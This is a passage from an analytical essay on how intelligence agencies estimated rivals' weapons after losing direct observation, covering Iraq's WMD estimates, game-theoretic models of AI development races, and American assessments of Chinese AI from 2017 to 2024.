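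Analysts had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons, and took longer to discover the error. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to making about 30,000 liters, some of it already in bombs and missile warheads. The admission came after Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected. A year earlier the inspectors had believed they had largely disarmed Iraq and were privately discussing a change to passive monitoring.

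Analysts concluded that Iraq was determined to have these weapons and was very good at hiding them, even from inspectors, since international inspectors had visited before 1990 and missed the nuclear program. These conclusions were sensible in 1995 but soon became outdated. Iraq had already destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991 and 1992, and Pollack thinks Saddam cut the remaining programs to a bare minimum in 1995 or 1996. Around the same time, Kamil's revelations convinced everyone else that Saddam would never make such cuts.

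### What the inspectors supplied

Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go into buildings in Iraq. When a defector said that Iraq was storing biological material at a site, or a satellite photographed unusual activity, Western intelligence agencies usually told UNSCOM, which sent inspectors to look. UNSCOM estimated that only about six of its roughly 250 inspections surprised the Iraqis, but Pollack says the inspectors could still usually tell, at least broadly, whether a source was right. Many agencies came to depend on the inspectors and did little to build up their own sources in Iraq, where the United States had no embassy.

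Iraq never accepted the inspections willingly. Iraqis once fired two rocket-propelled grenades into an UNSCOM building. Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of Saddam's palaces, saying the inspections were cover for a CIA plot against him. Most foreign governments thought this was an excuse for hiding weapons, but the United States was in fact running a covert campaign against Saddam. Its intelligence officers used UNSCOM's operations, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to gather information for that campaign. A country may therefore have good reasons to refuse inspectors access even if it has no weapons to hide.

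After December 1998 the agencies had satellites, a few intercepted messages, defectors, and reports from foreign intelligence services. Some of the loss of information resulted from the government's own choices. It used its technical collection mainly to watch air defenses in southern Iraq, where American pilots were flying, and until late 2002 it gave weapons programs in North Korea and Iran higher priority than Iraq's. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review for the CIA by former senior intelligence officers, found that when the war began, analysts were still relying heavily on information from before late 1998.

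### Four years without inspectors

The WMD Commission had access to the classified estimates, so readers can use its account to follow the agencies' judgments on each kind of weapon.

| Date | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | No firm evidence that work had resumed | Iraq would probably wait for fewer inspectors before resuming production | Could start limited production within weeks of inspections ending |
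| 1999 | No specific evidence, but more opportunity | Probably continuing to develop and produce agents | 10 to 100 metric tons of agent in stock |
| 2000 | No major steps toward a program | Large hidden production capacity | No evidence of large-scale production |
| 2001 | CIA suspects a centrifuge program | Producing at least three agents | No evidence of large-scale production |
| October 2002 | Rebuilding its program | Has weapons | 100 to 500 metric tons in stock, and production resumed |

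The estimate of Iraq's nuclear program did not rise sharply in 1999, which suggests that losing the inspectors was not enough to make analysts assume the worst. The agencies noted that Iraq now had more opportunity to cheat, but as late as December 2000 they did not think it had taken major steps on its nuclear program. The biological estimate rose somewhat in 1999 without reliable new intelligence. The larger increases came when the agencies received what looked like new evidence: an informant's reports in 2000, a purchase of aluminum tubes in 2001, and satellite pictures of trucks in 2002.

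Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) describes public warnings about Iraq that showed fairly low concern from 1998 to 2001, rose dramatically in 2002 and declined after the invasion. According to the report, no new evidence prompted the rise. It quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who told Congress in July 2003 that the coalition had acted because the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it see the evidence "in a dramatic new light". It also notes that in 2002 the intelligence agencies stopped telling Congress that only new inspections could settle the question.

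Carnegie's analysts used unclassified reports, which made the change look more sudden than it was. The classified biological estimate had been rising since 2000, under President Bill Clinton. Pollack, who was on the White House staff at the time, goes further, saying the October 2002 estimate matched what analysts had told officials in briefings for years. That may be true of the briefings, but the written nuclear assessments were much more cautious.

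### The October 2002 estimate

The agencies prepared their National Intelligence Estimate under time pressure that autumn, as the Bush administration was making its case against Iraq. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. The group had over 1,200 American and British experts, according to the Acronym Institute. Its final report, published in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, is usually called the Duelfer report.

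| | October 2002 estimate | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Rebuilding its program, with a weapon probably by 2010 | No attempt to rebuild after 1991; the ability to do so had decayed |
| Biological | Has weapons, mobile factories, and a larger program than before 1991 | Probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, much of it made in the past year | Destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
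| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents | Meant for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some exceed the UN range limit of 150 kilometers; up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | Right about the range, wrong about the Scuds |

The agencies had moderate confidence in the nuclear judgment and high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Yet the estimate contained the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs", quoted in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. The commission thought policymakers should have heard much more about how thin the evidence was.

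Some agencies dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw at most a limited nuclear effort. The Energy Department thought the aluminum tubes were for rockets, though it agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Air Force intelligence had produced the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles, but this time it doubted the majority view of the drones.

### Tubes, an informant and some trucks

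In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy. They soon had samples from a shipment that foreign authorities seized. The CIA decided that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, home to the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for Iraq's 81-millimeter rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

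The Army's specialists on conventional weapons nevertheless called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes. Their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Iraqis had copied. The agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story.

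The absence of inspectors cannot explain this mistake, because the Americans had the tubes, and the matching declaration dated from the years of inspection. The commission considered this a technical question that the agencies could have answered correctly at the time.

The biological estimate depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials code-named Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 they circulated almost 100 reports from him about trailer-mounted factories for biological agents. A foreign intelligence service was handling him and did not let the CIA question him until March 2004. Three other sources seemed to confirm the story with one report each, but American officials had already identified one of them as a fabricator in May 2002.

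Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. Curveball also said he was present when an accident at one of the factories killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records obtained after the war showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time. One CIA officer said that a representative of the foreign service warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be making things up. The warning did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the story in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

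The Curveball case is the best evidence that losing the inspectors distorted the estimate. UNSCOM used to check this kind of claim, and an inspector at the site could have quickly seen whether the wall was real. But the agencies might also have caught the error without inspectors if they had taken the warnings seriously.

Estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons rose because satellites photographed tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots, of a type that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons, and the number of sightings as a sign that Iraqi forces already had them in quantity, which would mean that Iraq had restarted production. At each step, they did not account for the doubt about the previous one. A later review of one of the most suspicious sites found ordinary maintenance and supply work.

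Analysts had seen more of this activity from March 2002 onward, but at least part of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion that same March, and it had not regularly photographed some of the depots before. Because nobody was on the ground to see what the trucks carried, the estimate went up as the United States collected more images.

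### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a hidden weapons program, and inspectors would detect such a program 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 such countries, 50 would have a program, and inspectors would miss five of them. They would also find nothing in the 50 countries without a program. Five of these 55 empty searches would be in countries with a program, so finding nothing lowers the chance that a country has one from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

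Now suppose the inspectors leave, and the satellites and informants that remain would detect a program only 20 percent of the time. They miss 40 of the 50 programs, so 40 of the 90 empty searches are in countries that have one, and the chance is about 44 percent. In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance of detecting a real program, the probability after finding nothing is:

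*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The departure of the inspectors changes *d* even if nothing inside the country changes. An analyst who says 44 percent instead of 9 is not exaggerating, because a weaker search rules out less.

A search also loses value with time. If a country that inspectors have cleared has a 10 percent chance of starting a program each year, the 9 percent chance that it has one grows to about 40 percent in four years, even if nobody sees anything suspicious. The agencies already had a version of this problem in 1997, when inspectors were still in Iraq. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether it had started.

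Analysts therefore had good reason to raise their estimate somewhat after 1998, but not all the reasons they gave were sound. A search that finds nothing can lower the probability of a program or leave it almost unchanged, but it cannot raise it, because a search always finds nothing when there is no program. The CIA wrote in a memorandum on the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Skilled concealment could explain why the inspectors had found nothing, but finding nothing was not evidence that the factories existed.

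The same problem arose in Iran after June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites and international inspectors could no longer verify its stock of enriched uranium.

### Old assumptions and a ruler who looked guilty

The WMD Commission mainly blamed poor collection and poor analysis. It did not object to the analysts' starting assumption that Iraq had kept some weapons, which was reasonable after the surprises of 1991 and 1995, but it criticized them for holding that assumption so firmly that they wanted proof Iraq had none. Such proof was as hard to provide as proof that the Soviets had no more missile bases. The analysts then dismissed contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. Kerr and colleagues noticed the same habit in analysts' requests to collectors. A detailed list of intelligence needs from about the time of the October estimate covered gaps in knowledge of the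 weapons programs, but not whether the programs existed.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied the failure for the government, was less critical of the analysts. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argues that better work would have made them less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. Given Saddam's record, hidden weapons were the more plausible explanation for much of the evidence. Jervis also partly defends treating doubtful reports as support for one another, since a ruler who makes one forbidden weapon probably makes others. The practice was still risky. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from the confidence about biological ones, so Curveball's fabricated reports helped to raise both estimates.

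Saddam's behavior made the assumption hard to give up. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Duelfer report on his aims, concludes that he wanted to end UN sanctions first and rebuild his weapons later, mainly because of Iran, which his officials considered Iraq's principal enemy in the region. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer also found that Saddam wanted the world to think he had more weapons than he did. A ruler in this position cannot easily convince the United States that he is disarmed without also revealing it to Iran.

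Pollack thinks enemies at home mattered more. Saddam had used chemical weapons against the Kurds, and may have feared that Kurds and Shiites would rise against him if they knew he had none left. Pollack is less convinced that Saddam was bluffing for prestige among Arab states, since the bluff brought him years of sanctions and little benefit. Saddam could have had all of these motives at once. Jervis criticizes the agencies for not noticing that Saddam's defiance in the months before the war was hard to understand whether or not he had weapons, since it made his overthrow almost certain.

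More spies might not have corrected the American mistake, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm. Iraqi generals and senior defense officials told the Iraq Survey Group that they had believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, though they knew nothing about it themselves. A spy among them could have sincerely reported that Iraq still had such weapons.

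### How much politics explains

The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the estimates, and every analyst it interviewed denied changing a judgment because of such pressure. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden change in October 2002 suggests political influence but does not prove it. Pollack heard many complaints from friends in the agencies that officials who disliked a finding made its author justify it sentence by sentence, but were much less demanding when a report made Iraq look dangerous.

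Jervis used two comparisons to test whether political pressure produced the belief that Iraq had active weapons programs. Foreign intelligence services held the same belief, even in countries that opposed the war. And the American agencies refused to endorse the claim that Saddam was allied with al-Qaeda, although the White House pushed hardest on it. Jervis accepts that the political climate discouraged doubt and encouraged too much certainty, but not that it produced the basic belief.

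The comparisons are convincing on that point, but the commission's own evidence makes its finding of no pressure look too simple. The Energy Department had rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program but still agreed that there was one, partly because of reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Nobody had to order the department to agree, and its analyst denied any pressure, but the analyst also told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

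### When the inspectors came back

The new inspectors found no weapons programs. They found nothing at a site American intelligence had considered important for biological weapons, and they saw Iraqis using the aluminum tubes in rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which handled the nuclear inspections, agreed that the tubes were probably for rockets. It recognized the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. In February 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported no evidence that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or significant programs. Neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered their main conclusions.

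Their starting belief explains part of this. An analyst who was already 90 percent sure that Iraq had a program, and thought the inspectors had a 20 percent chance of finding it, would still be 88 percent sure after they found nothing. Even an analyst who gave them a 90 percent chance would still be 47 percent sure. Analysts also had some reason to doubt the search, since the inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the leads that Britain gave them. But the inspectors had checked specific claims, and a claim that turns out to be false should count against its source, however large the country is.

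Jervis suspects that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers could see that war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped examining the evidence carefully. On the eve of Powell's speech, when a colleague questioned the use of Curveball's claims, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". But in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), Jervis still lists the failure to reconsider as a puzzle and calls his own answer a conjecture.

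One episode suggests that the agencies could still revise their judgments. In October 2002 they had said that Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software covering the United States strongly suggested it was considering drone attacks there. By January 2003 CIA analysts thought the attempt might have been accidental, and in early March they told policymakers that it was an open question whether it showed any such intent. The agencies could retreat on this detail because the case for war did not depend on it, whereas withdrawing the judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction would have undermined that case weeks before the invasion.

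A longer search might not have prevented the war. Jervis argues that inspections could never have proved beyond doubt that Iraq had disarmed. Duelfer's investigators had free access to the country, yet he told the Senate that he could not completely rule out leftover stocks, though he judged there were none, according to RFE/RL. Inspectors could at best have made hidden weapons seem unlikely, and even a small remaining chance might have been enough to justify war for leaders who thought being caught unprepared would be far worse than fighting an unnecessary war. Jervis found no evidence that George W. Bush or the British prime minister, Tony Blair, believed Iraq could be disarmed while Saddam stayed in power.

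## Mathematical models of races between rivals who cannot see each other, 2013 to 2026

Historical cases cannot isolate the effect of losing sight of a rival, because the governments involved were always reacting to other things as well. In a mathematical model, researchers can vary what the rivals know while holding everything else fixed, and calculate how much care each would take. In some models, rivals take the biggest risks when they see each other clearly, which gives some reason to doubt that lost contact leads to racing.

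### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

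A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point in the race by dropping its precautions, so most weak teams cannot catch up that way when *µ* is large.

The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could gain by changing only its own, under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own capability; and every team knows every team's capability.

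If two teams have an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a maximum capability (*µ*) of 1.8, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), or 0.9. A team that cut this by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.56 of a percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.005, because it already has an even chance of winning and the cut would make any win one percentage point more likely to end in disaster.

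If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take more risks because precautions benefit a team only if it wins, and weak teams rarely win. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so the stronger team has to be able to beat it even then.

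| Capabilities of the two teams | Disaster risk if neither knows any | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.7 and 0.3 | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 10% | 40% | 45% |

Teams that can see each other face twice the risk when the race is close and none when one team is far ahead. On average, their risk is slightly higher in this example, but the comparison depends on the numbers chosen. With a maximum capability of 4, the risk is 23 percent if both teams know both capabilities and 8 percent if each knows only its own. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is lower when both teams know both capabilities, at 42 percent rather than 56 percent.

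The gap is wide at a maximum of 4 because, as the maximum rises, two weak teams become rare much faster than two close ones. When each team knows only its own capability, a careless team can win only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, a careless team can win if the two are close in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams know more about capabilities, but their own results at lower enmity show that this does not always hold. Their safest condition, in which teams do not know even their own capabilities, has little to do with losing contact, because a state that loses sight of its rival still knows a good deal about its own program. They thought this condition was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The relevant comparison for a state that loses contact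 is between knowing both capabilities and knowing only its own, and in the model either can be more dangerous.

### Adding luck

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the setup, limit it to two states and add luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

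*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. The older model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

In the paper's plotted example, where enmity is 0.9 and maximum capability is 1.44, disclosing both states' capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As *m* falls, luck matters more, so two closely matched states gain less by cutting safety and quickly restore their precautions. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states, whose incentives change more slowly.

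Decisiveness probably rises as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it pressed ahead with less caution. If AI follows this pattern, two countries would benefit from showing each other their capabilities early, but might do harm by revealing late in the race that they are level. Nobody can measure *m* for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how fast and how certain the competitors expect progress to be.

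Their historical examples vary in quality. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States settled on its largest missile force after it had stopped believing in the missile gap. The model is also about cutting safety to be first with a new technology, so it is of little use for predicting how many missiles a state will build. Sputnik is a better example. The Soviet Union openly showed that it was slightly ahead, and the United States, which had given its satellite program low priority, launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

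### Watching for a rival to slow down

In both models each side chooses its safety level once, so neither can respond to what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Only further development creates risk, so the danger ends when both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh think their model may also apply to the United States and China.

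If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past a certain point, because whichever stops there knows that its rival will notice and follow. If the news takes time, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps going. With a long enough delay, both may race until disaster occurs. In the paper's numerical example, disaster arrives on average after one unit of time, but racing until disaster can sustain itself only if the news takes more than 15 units on average. Even slow detection would therefore rule this out, provided each firm is sure that the other is rational.

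The result changes if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. A modest improvement in visibility can then end cooperation that a large improvement would restore. In an example where each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8 percent, the two can still stop together if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach the other. If the news arrives somewhat faster, they can't, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first is worth the risk only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units.

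Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the firms can avoid all risk by keeping their best models level with it, but each firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them. If safety advances at half the speed at which a firm could develop AI, and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly develops at full speed will be three months of full-speed work ahead before its rival notices.

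Whether this temptation ruins cooperation depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, however quickly they see each other's models. They can sustain one if the risk is high enough, even if they see each other's models only after a long delay. Between these extremes, they can cooperate only if the delay is short. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten this delay by reporting on models before deployment.

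*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to make developers more secretive, in which case racing and lost visibility would reinforce each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for a secret American project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Rivals may keep pace with the project if their spies can penetrate it, or fear it enough to attack if their spies cannot.

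### The security dilemma and the problem of bluffing

The race models are closely related to the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described it as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less so. Two states that want only safety can therefore end up competing. The problem is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this distinction is one of the conditions a state needs to reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself. The distinction is hard to draw for AI, because a model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own systems or attack someone else's. A government might therefore see exactly what its rival's model can do and still not know how the rival intends to use it.

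*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each could instead pay $20 to fight a war that it has an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer a split such as $40 and $60. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon points out that the two could correct this mistake by sharing what they know, so ignorance alone cannot explain the war. They fail to do so because each has a reason to misrepresent its strength. In a technology race, a state may face less competition if it convinces its rival that it is far ahead. Khrushchev had this incentive to exaggerate, which gave Americans a reason to doubt him even when he was telling the truth.

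Uncertainty about a rival can sometimes reduce tension. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If those countries were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, almost no promise would reassure them, partly because a government's intentions may change once it has that power. Countries that doubt the United States will get so far ahead need less reassurance and have less reason to attack first.

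### What the models leave out

The players in the race models reason correctly from what they know. A team that cannot see its rival weighs each capability the rival might have by how likely it is, and does not plan for the worst case. The models therefore cannot show whether losing sight of a rival makes a team overestimate it. Fearon also leaves biased estimates out of his theory, because he wants to explain wars between fully rational states.

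A biased estimate could make a race much more dangerous. Suppose the team with a capability of 1.7 thinks its rival's is 1.5 when it is really 0.3. It would cut its safety level from 1 to 0.2 and accept an 80 percent risk of disaster in a race it could have won safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. An underestimate can also be dangerous, because a leader that takes its time may lose to a rival that takes few precautions.

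These models also mostly leave out domestic politics. Each state has one estimate and one set of goals, whereas the American armed services disagreed with one another over the missile gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence, notes that a ruling party is trying to stay in power. It also suggests that later models include uncertainty about who is ahead and by how much.

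The models of 2013 and 2023 also treat visibility as knowledge of a rival's capability. Neither side sees the other's precautions, so each must work out what a rational rival would choose. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead includes a chance that outsiders discover which developers are ignoring safety. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but one caught ignoring safety earns nothing. If a careless developer works one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60 percent of the market instead of half. In a single round, carelessness earns more on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in six.

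In this model, a better view of a rival encourages caution because it shows outsiders how careless the rival is rather than how close the race is. But the penalty for carelessness depends on customers refusing to buy an unsafe product, so it would not deter a secret military program that sells nothing.

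## American estimates of Chinese AI and narrowing contact, 2017 to 2024

American analysts of Chinese AI had far more to read than the CIA officers who worked on Soviet bombers. Chinese researchers published thousands of AI papers a year, and companies announced new models in press releases. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Analysts had to work out which of these papers, announcements and targets were evidence of how good Chinese AI was.

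### Early warnings

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to the 2017 plan and argues that technology companies encouraged those fears to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind Chinese competitors.

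In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government advisory panel with many members from industry, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the AI race with China was "already over" (DW, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says*, 2021). Taipei Times (2021) cited Western intelligence assessments that China would probably dominate AI and several other technologies within about a decade.

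The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) rejected Chaillan's claim within days. Chaillan then said he had been misquoted, in a post reproduced in Overt Defense's *I Never Said We Lost The AI War* (2021). He now said the United States would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, but he still thought China was already leading in AI. China's lead was hard to believe even in 2021, when a prominent new Chinese project was inspired by GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before.

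### What the indicators measured

Many warnings relied on counts of papers and patents. China published more AI research articles than the United States, a lead that a congressional commission still cited in 2024, according to The Decoder. But a 2006 Chinese government plan had set national targets for publishing papers and filing patents, so the counts partly measured how well Chinese institutions met those targets. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, found that China still had trouble turning its research and patents into major innovations.

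Some Americans thought China's large population gave it an advantage in data. Records of faces and payments help a company build facial recognition or credit scoring systems, but they are of little use for training a language model, which learns mostly from text. By 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thought each country had some advantages in data.

The size of a model could also mislead, because a developer can add parameters without making a model much more capable. In 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba announced a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3, but few people now remember it as a rival to GPT-3.

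The plan's 2030 goal was evidence of ambition, though its targets were modest. It aimed for a Chinese AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, according to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In 2024, a market research firm was already projecting an AI industry worth $155 billion in China that year and $224 billion in the United States.

Spending figures depended on what the speaker counted. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, found that American private investment in AI was almost three times China's. They could both be right if Wang was counting only government money. Lewis argued that with so many statistics, and so little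 agreement on which mattered, people could select figures to support any story.

### The missile gap as a warning

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared talk of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. It pointed out that the United States and its allies still dominated the semiconductor supply chain and the most influential AI research, and that more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed after graduating. It also cited AI expert Missy Cummings's argument that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lure others into expensive efforts to match it. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had worked in a similar way.

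The article oversimplifies the Cold War history. It says the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, but the agencies' agreed figure that September was 10 to 25 launchers. Its other example, the American atomic bomb, partly supports racing. Germany had decided against an all-out bomb program by June 1942, but the article accepts that American scientists were right to push for a bomb that year, given how little they knew.

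Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had set up and led two Pentagon organizations for military AI. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, told senators that exaggerated claims and uncertainty about other countries' military AI were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". He feared that the United States and China would rush to deploy untested and possibly unsafe systems. The testimony describes the kind of overreaction that people usually blame on the bomber and missile gaps, though it does not mention either one.

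Shanahan asked for regularly updated net assessments of the United States, China and Russia, covering each military's technology and funding and how it was reorganizing to use AI. He also wanted official and unofficial talks that included defense representatives with hands-on experience of AI. He rejected the idea that the United States had lost, and said China's military was having similar trouble putting AI into wide use. But he also wanted the Pentagon to make "bigger AI bets" and said the country must not slow down.

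Chinese military writers described some of these problems themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to find what obstacles Chinese defense experts saw to their own use of AI. American assessments had often left out such views. The writers may have exaggerated the obstacles, since officers who want more money have a reason to stress them.

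Others thought Americans were underestimating China. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, found Chinese innovation "much stronger than previously understood". It also wanted the government to set up new research institutes and an industrial development bank, which were easier to justify if China was a strong rival. But its warning had some merit. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" in AI, according to the Atlantic Council. Thirteen months later, DeepSeek's R1 model made that lead look much smaller.

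### CSET's proposal to watch Chinese research

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, proposed using published sources to keep a permanent watch on Chinese work toward general AI. They cited the missile gap as one reason. They feared that Americans who took Chinese declarations at face value would support a crash program and start an unnecessary arms race. They also thought China was unlikely to allow safety inspections of its AI infrastructure.

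Hannas and colleagues' method was to build a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and the links between them, and then periodically search journals, news and websites for 100 to 200 key terms in Chinese and English. They listed signs for analysts to look for, including larger budgets, concentrations of computing power, the hiring of foreign specialists, research on AI safety, and the disappearance of well-known researchers, which might mean their work had become secret. They thought a team of 11, most of them Chinese linguists, would be enough to start. By their account, China had about 100,000 people following foreign science and technology.

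Hannas and colleagues tested the method on Xiamen University, whose AGI program an earlier survey had dropped from its list. Their searches found a new AI institute, papers on AGI, 93 papers co-written with researchers at the technology company Tencent, and conference slides on the definition of AGI by the dean of the university's humanities college. They admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI program, but thought this hardly mattered because the university was moving back toward such research. The searches found plenty of evidence of interest in AGI, but none of how far the university's research had progressed.

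They openly acknowledged missing developments in Wuhan. In 2020 they had compiled a list of Chinese government grants for brain-related AI research, which averaged a little over $100,000. They left out two grants to Wuhan professors, for $10.2 million and $2.8 million, as outliers. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing center there in May 2021, although it was public news. Two months later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced a major general AI project that used the center.

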